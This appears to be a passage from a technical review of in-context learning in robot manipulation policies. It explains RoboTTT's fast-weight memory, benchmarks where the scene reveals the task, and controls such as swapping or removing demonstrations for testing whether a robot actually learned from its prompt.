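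The roboticist Chris Paxton is more doubtful that such an ability emerges without specific training. Paxton (2026) discusses both companies' results in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* and says that robot models, unlike language models, often need such training to use an earlier video. Patel and colleagues note that Generalist AI credits the scale of pretraining and Skild AI the diversity of tasks, and that neither company isolated the cause in a controlled study. S1 has handled far longer tasks than GEN-1.5, but this doesn't show which kind of training is better, because a ten-minute demonstration would not fit in GEN-1.5's context.

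### How RoboTTT stores a video in fast weights

Long videos take a transformer a lot of memory and computation, because it keeps a record of every earlier step and processes all of it at each new one. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory of fixed size instead. (Yunfan Jiang was also the first author of VIMA.) The memory is a set of small networks inside the policy. Their weights, called "fast weights", change at every time step while the robot works. The rest of the policy has "slow weights", which stay fixed after training.

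As in attention, the policy computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ for each token. It then takes one step of gradient descent that makes the small network $f_W$ better at turning the key into the value:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \big\lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The updated network answers the query, and its output $f_{W_t}(q_t)$ goes to the rest of the policy.

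Suppose the small network is a single fast weight that multiplies its input, starting at 0, with a step size of 0.1. The first key is 1 and its value is 2. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4, so the weight moves to 0.4. If the same pair appears again, the error is smaller and the weight moves to 0.72. A query of 1 now gives 0.72, and more repeats would bring the output closer to 2. In the real system, each small network has two layers and, together with its connections, about ten million slow and fast weights. Ordinary training sets the starting point $W_0$ and how the policy computes keys, values and queries, so that these updates keep what helps predict actions.

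Jiang and colleagues added 16 of these layers to GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model. Attention handles information within one time step, and the fast weights carry information from one step to the next. They trained the largest version on sequences of 8,000 steps, about four and a half minutes at 30 steps per second. The time per action did not grow with the length of the history.

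The human videos showed people assembling toy electrical circuits. The roughly 80 possible assemblies differed in their components, order and number of pieces. The researchers trained the policy on 20 and kept the other 60 for testing. In training, they joined a human video to a robot recording of the same assembly. The video updated the fast weights, but the policy had to predict actions only in the robot's part. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so it did not specify which circuit to build.

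Given one video of a new assembly, RoboTTT built it correctly in six of ten attempts. A version with Gated DeltaNet, another fixed-size memory, failed all ten because it chose the wrong components or assembled them in the wrong order. This is good evidence that RoboTTT used the video. But the policy had already trained on six hours of robot data from this one task, so the video showed a new combination within a familiar task. S1's plant potting differed much more from its training.

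RoboTTT's average completion score over three assembly tasks rose from 43.9% after pretraining with 1,000 steps of context to 71.5% with 8,000 steps. Gated DeltaNet did not benefit from longer training sequences. In the main comparison, RoboTTT finished a ten-stage assembly lasting about five minutes in two of ten attempts, and no other policy finished it.

Jiang and colleagues used the same method to teach recovery from mistakes. They let the robot's failed movements update the fast weights and trained the policy to predict a person's corrections. This raised scores on a toy-car task by 33% on average for the two policies with memory, compared with 13% for training on the corrections in the usual way. When the robot missed a screw with its drill, it could lift the drill and try again. LocoFormer also adapts to its own failures, but keeps them in a transformer's context.

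### Do fast weights count as weight updates?

In-context learning requires fixed weights, but RoboTTT updates some of its weights 30 times a second. Huang and colleagues therefore class RoboTTT as parameter adaptation, a category that includes any system that updates a neural component during use, even if the rest of the model stays frozen. They recommend restoring such a system's original weights to see how much the updates contributed.

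Restoring RoboTTT's weights would erase the video, much as deleting a demonstration from a transformer's context does. The policy already returns to $W_0$ at the start of every attempt, and a new circuit doesn't require a separate training job or a new stored model. In these respects the fast weights behave like a memory of the current input.

The mathematics makes the boundary harder to draw. In the example with a single fast weight, let $r_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$ be what the weight still got wrong when pair $i$ arrived. Starting from 0, the output for a query $q$ after all the updates is

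$$f_W(q) = 2\eta \sum_i r_i\,(k_i q).$$

With remainders of 2 and 1.6, this gives 0.2 × (2 + 1.6) = 0.72, as before. The formula is linear attention, in which each key-query product is a score and each remainder is a value. Gradient descent therefore carries out a form of attention here, the converse of von Oswald and colleagues' finding that attention can carry out gradient descent.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, proved that a similar rewriting works for more complex fast networks if their last layer is linear. They also question whether such networks store and retrieve memories. They retrained the models from scratch with the updates reversed, so that each update worsened the fit between keys and values, and performance hardly changed. Their tests covered language and image models, not robots.

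RoboTTT's advantage over Gated DeltaNet more likely comes from the extra, nonlinear layer in RoboTTT's small networks than from gradient descent during use. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these networks with linear ones, the score on the toy-car task fell by 27%. They nevertheless attribute the advantage to gradient descent during use, which they say Gated DeltaNet lacks. But Liu and colleagues point out that DeltaNet and its variants are equivalent to fast weights in a single linear layer trained with a squared error, so in a sense Gated DeltaNet updates its weights too.

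RoboTTT does not learn in context by the strict definition, because its weights change. For someone using the robot, it differs from a transformer mainly in that the history takes up a fixed amount of space and the policy cannot look up an old frame exactly. GEN-1.5's ten updates are a clearer case of weight change, because they run before the task on a separate set of recordings and produce a new model.

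*WAM-TTT* (2026) describes a system between these two. It runs several updates on human videos before the robot starts, changing only its fast weights, and then holds them fixed during the task. On nine tasks in unfamiliar homes, it averaged 46.2% progress, while a version of the same model with the videos in its context averaged 7.1%. The model scored 32.5% with no human videos, so putting them in the context hurt performance, and the comparison is weaker evidence for fast weights than the gap suggests. The developers suggest that the model had too little training in using videos this way. When they tried a better method of conditioning on the whole video on one task, the gap shrank to 66.7% against 50.0%.

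## How to tell whether a robot learned from its prompt

*WAM-TTT* tested a model with and without human videos in its context, and only that comparison showed that the videos hurt performance. A high score needs the same check, because a robot can succeed after a demonstration without having learned from it.

Sometimes the scene alone shows what the task is. A robot facing a single open drawer will probably close it whatever its prompt contains. The training data may also have included the task, or one very like it, so the policy just repeats what it usually does in that situation. Or the demonstration may have helped only by selecting a skill the robot already had. This is task recognition, which is useful but is not learning a new task.

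### Benchmarks where the scene reveals the task

A robot can complete some tasks in LIBERO, the benchmark behind many results on prompted robots, without an instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models on LIBERO with and without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 98.4% of attempts on the Object tasks with an instruction and 98.2% without one. On the Goal tasks, removing the instruction reduced its success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%.

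The difference comes from how LIBERO's task files set up the tasks. According to *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), each of the ten Object tasks has its own scene, and the robot must always put an object in a basket. All ten Goal tasks share one scene. A policy that did the same Goal task every time would succeed in 10% of attempts, which is what OpenVLA-OFT scored.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure the problem with "scene entropy", the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who can see the scene:

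$$H = \sum_s w_s \sum_t q_{st}\,\log_2\frac{1}{q_{st}}.$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of training demonstrations that take place in scene $s$, and $q_{st}$ is the share of that scene's demonstrations that show task $t$. If all tasks are equally common, a scene with $K$ tasks contributes $w_s \log_2 K$ bits. LIBERO's four main suites have 40 tasks. The ten Goal tasks contribute $\tfrac{10}{40}\log_2 10 \approx 0.83$ bits, and two long tasks that share a living room contribute $\tfrac{2}{40} \times 1 = 0.05$. The other 28 add nothing, because each has its own starting arrangement. The total is 0.88 bits, as Guo and colleagues report.

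The RoboFollow benchmark has 75 tasks in six scenes, for 3.78 bits. π0.5 averaged 55.7% on it for choosing the right targets and actions when given an instruction, and 12.3% when the instruction was empty.

Patel and colleagues describe similar faults in other tests. In the simulated benchmarks Meta-World and RLBench, a robot can often tell the task from the scene alone, and the original LIBERO tests only tasks from training. VIMA-Bench comes closest to what they needed, because its prompts specify tasks held out of training, but its robot can only rearrange objects with fixed movements. They therefore extended LIBERO until one scene had 174 tasks and another had 321.

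Most of this evidence concerns written instructions. A demonstration would be just as redundant in a scene that allows only one task.

### An example with three bins

Suppose a block lies in front of three bins, and one recorded demonstration shows which bin it belongs in. All three are equally likely, so the demonstration has to supply $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of information. Training covered the left and middle bins but not the right-hand one. The arm completes 90% of the placements it attempts.

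| Success rate (%) | Left | Middle | Right (held out) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the left bin | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Guesses among the three bins | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recognises the two familiar tasks | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Follows half its demonstrations, otherwise guesses | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Follows every demonstration | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A policy that ignores the demonstration averages 30%. An average of 60% could come from a policy that recognises two routines perfectly or from one that follows any demonstration half the time. Separate results for each bin distinguish the two. A 90% score on the right bin shows that the policy took the destination from the demonstration, although it could still have learned the rule "put the block where the demonstration puts it" in training.

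With $K$ equally likely tasks, let $u$ be the fraction of attempts in which the policy follows the demonstration, and let it guess in the others. If it completes a fraction $e$ of what it attempts, its success rate is

$$S = e\left(u + \frac{1-u}{K}\right).$$

For $S = 0.6$, $e = 0.9$ and $K = 3$, this gives $u = 0.5$. But a clumsy policy with $e = 0.6$ that followed every demonstration would get the same score. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the robot with the task fully specified, which measures $e$ separately.

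Robot papers often report ten attempts per task, few enough for luck to affect the result. A policy with a 30% chance of success on each attempt will succeed six or more times in about one of every 20 such tests. The test is much stronger when the robot must choose among many alternatives. RoboTTT also succeeded in six of ten attempts, but it had about 80 possible circuits to choose from. Random guessing among 80 circuits would be right two or more times in ten less than 1% of the time.

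### Removing the prompt and swapping it

The simplest control is to remove the prompt. NOLO, a navigation policy that Huang and colleagues discuss, succeeded in 43.7% of attempts with a video of the building in its context and in 33.6% without it. The video helped, but the policy achieved about three quarters of that success rate without it.

A large drop in success after the prompt is removed is harder to interpret, because an empty prompt may simply be an unfamiliar input. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0's average success on LIBERO fell from 94.2% to 18.5% without instructions. But when π0 was given instructions for other feasible tasks in familiar scenes, it completed the instructed task in only 9.6% of attempts and the task it had trained on in that scene in 45.0%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% and the trained one in 78.6%. Some failures may reflect a lack of skill,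 since the models had rarely or never practised the new tasks in those scenes, but that can't explain why they so often did the old task instead.

Replacing the prompt with one for another feasible task is therefore a better test than removing it. In the example, a policy that follows demonstrations should switch from the left bin to the middle one when the demonstration does. Huang and colleagues add another check, using a robot that packs kits of parts. The robot should change how many parts it packs when the demonstration shows a different number, but not when a different person packs the same number.

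The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing the same checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) with matched, mismatched and absent context. Comparing two separately trained models mixes the effects of the prompt and the training. Xiang and colleagues' comparison in *Entangle* has this limitation because the version without human videos was a different model.

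A policy can pass the swap test while using its prompt only as a label. On RoboFollow's spatial instructions, such as "to the left of", π0 chose correctly 98.2% of the time in familiar layouts. When Guo and colleagues exchanged the objects' positions and kept the instruction, π0's score fell to zero. π0 had probably learned to associate each instruction with a place on the table. A good test therefore also changes the scene while keeping the prompt fixed, as Patel and colleagues did by turning the drawing board.

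### A different action is not always the right one

A change in a robot's actions is not enough to show that it used its context, though researchers sometimes treat it as enough. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) shows why. In one of its tasks, a robot picks up a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the current image is the same in either case and the robot has to rely on memory to know which tray is correct.

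One study tested a policy with fixed weights by giving it two different histories with the same current input and the same random numbers. It checked whether the action changed, whether it went towards the right tray and made physical progress there, and whether this held for every pair of histories and every random seed. The action changed in all 64 pairs, but the policy was fully reliable in only 20. In another task, every action changed, but both histories led the robot to the same choice. On a real two-armed robot, five of nine completed returns ended at the wrong tray, about as many as guessing would produce.

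The same procedure would work for demonstrations. An evaluator would freeze the robot in front of the three bins, give it two different demonstrations and score the direction of its first movement. This also separates choosing the wrong bin from dropping the block, which both count as failures in a single success rate. The difference matters for a model such as RICL, which often reached for the right object but then failed to finish the task.

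### Corrupting or replacing the demonstration

Corrupting part of a prompt can show which information the policy uses, as random labels did for language models and removing the images or the actions did for BPP's drawings. A drop in performance is informative only if the corruption removed something the task required. VIMA's performance fell only slightly when words were swapped, which suggested that it needed little of the sentence.

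Another option is to vary the number of demonstrations, but the results can be hard to interpret. *LMAct*, a benchmark of games and simulated control, gave models up to 512 expert episodes and often found little gain. Huang and colleagues point out that when more examples don't improve performance, it could mean the first few were enough, the models ignored them, or the models could not carry out what they had understood.

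Replacing the demonstration with a sentence or a goal image tests whether the demonstration does more than identify the task. The replacement should contain the same task information. A goal image does so only when the final arrangement is all that matters, which is not the case in ICRT's poking tasks. For a video of a long procedure, Huang and colleagues suggest a written list of the same steps in the same order. If the robot did as well with the list, the video's advantage would have come from its content rather than its format.

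### Matching data, weights and attempts

Retraining a model to use demonstrations may also make it better at moving the arm. Huang and colleagues recommend testing the original and retrained models on the same prompts. Suppose the original succeeds in 20% of attempts without a demonstration and 22% with one, while the retrained model succeeds in 40% without and 42% with. Retraining has roughly doubled the success rate, but a demonstration still adds only two percentage points. If the retrained model instead succeeded in 25% without and 60% with, most of its improvement would come from using the demonstration.

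Comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning should give both methods the same demonstrations and count all the work involved. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* points out that a system whose weights stay fixed during use may still have needed training or robot experience beforehand. S1 needs just one demonstration of a new task, but it was trained on up to 100,000 hours of recordings. That much training is worthwhile if the robot will learn many tasks, but hard to justify for one. Huang and colleagues propose measuring "changeover time", from receiving a new task to doing it at the required quality, to compare prompting, fine-tuning and ordinary programming directly.

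For agents that learn from their own trials, extra attempts are a confound. A robot that succeeds half the time and learns nothing will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues isolate the benefit of memory at attempt $n$ as

$$\Delta_n = S_n^{\text{keep}} - S_n^{\text{reset}},$$

the success rate with earlier attempts in memory minus the rate after clearing them. Both robots must have made the same number of earlier attempts, and the experimenter must put the objects back each time. Otherwise a half-finished job on the table could pass for something the robot remembered.

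### How new was the task?

Huang and colleagues distinguish four things a prompt can do: specify a command, identify a familiar routine, combine known relations, or teach an unfamiliar rule. The first two require no new knowledge of how to do the task, and the third requires only a new combination of familiar parts.

Teaching a rule requires enough examples to exclude the alternatives. If a tray has one slot each for small, medium and large blocks, there are six ways to assign the sizes to the slots. One demonstration with a small block leaves two possibilities, and a second with a medium block leaves one. No robot could reliably place a large block after only the first demonstration, so a failure would not show that it cannot learn rules. *Show-Harness*, a system described by Huang and colleagues, came closer to a real test. Its model had to work out the meanings of arbitrarily named robot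 commands by using them. It succeeded in one of 20 episodes and identified 23.3% of the meanings.

A robot that follows the rule with familiar objects may still fail with a new one, for example because a mug has an unusual handle. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing the object the robot moves, then the object that receives it, then both, while keeping the demonstrated relation the same. Each condition should include runs with the right demonstration, no demonstration, and a demonstration of something else.

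"One demonstration" can mean very different amounts of information. If the alternatives are equally likely, a demonstration must supply 1.58 bits to identify one of three sweater folds and 6.3 bits to identify one of 80 circuits. An arbitrary drawing requires far more. GEN-1.5's recordings last a few seconds and mostly include action data, while S1's are long videos of human hands without it. *Instant-Fold* needs one human demonstration, but Huang and colleagues note that it also receives depth images and estimated contact points, which a person may have corrected.

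### The cases compared

The grades below are judgements based on what the developers disclosed about their training data. The last column lists the comparisons that help show what the context contributed.

| Case | Content of the context | Trained to use it? | Novelty tested | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, altered arithmetic | Up to 512 solved problems | Not specifically | Unfamiliar rule | No examples; rule in words |
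| Regression transformers | Inputs and outputs | Yes | New function, familiar family | Closest training function; task diversity |
| Algorithm Distillation | Own attempts and rewards | Yes | New goal, familiar search | Same method with expert data |
| LocoFormer | Own states and actions | Yes | New body, familiar command | First attempt against later ones |
| VIMA | Words and pictures, few demonstrations | Yes | Combination | Damaged words; no prompt (rebuilt model) |
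| MIDAS | Words and pictures, more demonstrations | Yes | Combination | No demonstration pretraining; equal training time |
| ICRT | Robot recording | Yes | Familiar movement, new object | Goal image; different training data |
| BPP | Robot or gripper recording | Yes | Combination; new drawings | Sentence; goal image; damaged prompt; task diversity |
| Instant Policy | Points from a few demonstrations | Yes | Combination; some rule inference | Final state only; number of demonstrations |
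| Contact Trajectory Prompting | Recording with forces | Yes | Familiar movement, new object | Swapped demonstration |
| GPT-4 Turbo with keypoints | Ten demonstrations as numbers | Not for robots | New positions, demonstrated task | Other learners with the same data |
| GPT-6 Astra | Images, recorded poses and commands | Not for robots | Unclear | No demonstration; images only |
| RICL | Four retrieved moments | Yes | Familiar movement, new object | Original model; copying; fine-tuning |
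| S1 | Video of the whole task | Yes | New long tasks, some new movements | Sentence with equal data; fine-tuning |
| GEN-1.5 | Short recording | No | Unclear | Fine-tuning |
| RoboTTT | Human video, in fast weights | Yes | Combination | Different memory design |

Explicit swaps are rare, but some tests include them by design. A blank board doesn't show what to draw, so testing BPP on 50 figures amounts to swapping the demonstration 50 times. RoboTTT's instruction was the same for every circuit, so only the video could identify the right one. S1's plant-potting scene is much less ambiguous, since a pot, soil, a plant and a watering can already suggest the task. But these objects don't show how to do it, and the policy prompted with sentences did far worse on such unseen tasks. GEN-1.5's results don't include even a run without a prompt.

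The robot policies that made the best use of demonstrations were mostly trained on data in which the demonstration was necessary. ICRT failed when it was trained only on DROID, and MIDAS depended on its pretraining. Both results fit this pattern. GEN-1.5 is the main exception, unless repetition in its recordings had the same effect as such data. General language models are a partial exception, because they learned to use examples from text, and people converted the robot's world into numbers or tool requests for them.

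The results are mixed on whether a demonstration works better than a sentence. BPP did better with demonstrations on new combinations but worse on three familiar sweater folds, and S1's advantage appeared only with more data. Extra demonstrations helped Instant Policy when the objects varied but brought no clear gain for Nguyen and colleagues' policy. These differences are not surprising if a prompt's value depends on how much it adds to what the scene and the training already supply.

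### Where the classifications conflict

Huang and colleagues sort methods by how they turn context into action. Context-conditioned policies predict actions directly. Geometric transfer takes a recorded motion, fits it to the objects' new positions and replays it. World-model-based control predicts what will happen and uses the prediction to choose or produce actions. Skill- and agent-based execution selects skills, writes programs or requests movements that other software carries out.

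This classification is useful for seeing what can go wrong. Replay fails if the software matches the wrong handle, and an agent fails if none of its tools can make the required movement. But the classification does little to separate the robots in the table. VIMA, ICRT, BPP, RICL, S1, GEN-1.5 and LocoFormer all fall into the first family, although they range from a robot that reads a picture to one that learns from its own falls. Instant Policy also belongs there, despite its geometric graph, because it generates a new motion instead of replaying the recorded one. GPT-6 Astra belongs to the last family because it requests movements.

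Huang and colleagues contrast their scheme with another review of robot manipulation, which uses four axes: what the context contains, what the robot must infer from it, how the robot adapts, and what kind of transfer the tests demonstrate. These axes separate the cases better, because two policies with the same design can get very different help from their prompts. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* instead divides the field into demonstrations, records of the robot's own actions, and retrieved context. RICL fits the first and third categories because it retrieves demonstrations. Huang and colleagues treat retrieval as a mechanism that any of the four families can use. *Any2Act* (2026), which introduces another demonstration-prompted policy, compares its rivals by their training data, the kinds of demonstrator they accept, and whether they read the whole demonstration or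 track progress through it.

RoboTTT is the hardest case to classify. Huang and colleagues class it as both a context-conditioned policy and parameter adaptation, which is consistent because these are separate questions in their scheme. Patel and colleagues first list it with methods that update weights, which they contrast with methods that keep weights fixed, and then mention it among in-context methods that use human video.

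The broadest disagreement is about what counts as context. Huang and colleagues include written instructions, so a robot that obeys a new sentence can count as learning in context. Patel and colleagues study only recordings of what a robot or handheld gripper sensed and did. Moeini and colleagues require performance to rise with experience. LocoFormer meets that requirement, but a single successful run after a demonstration does not. The number of robots that "learn in context" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.
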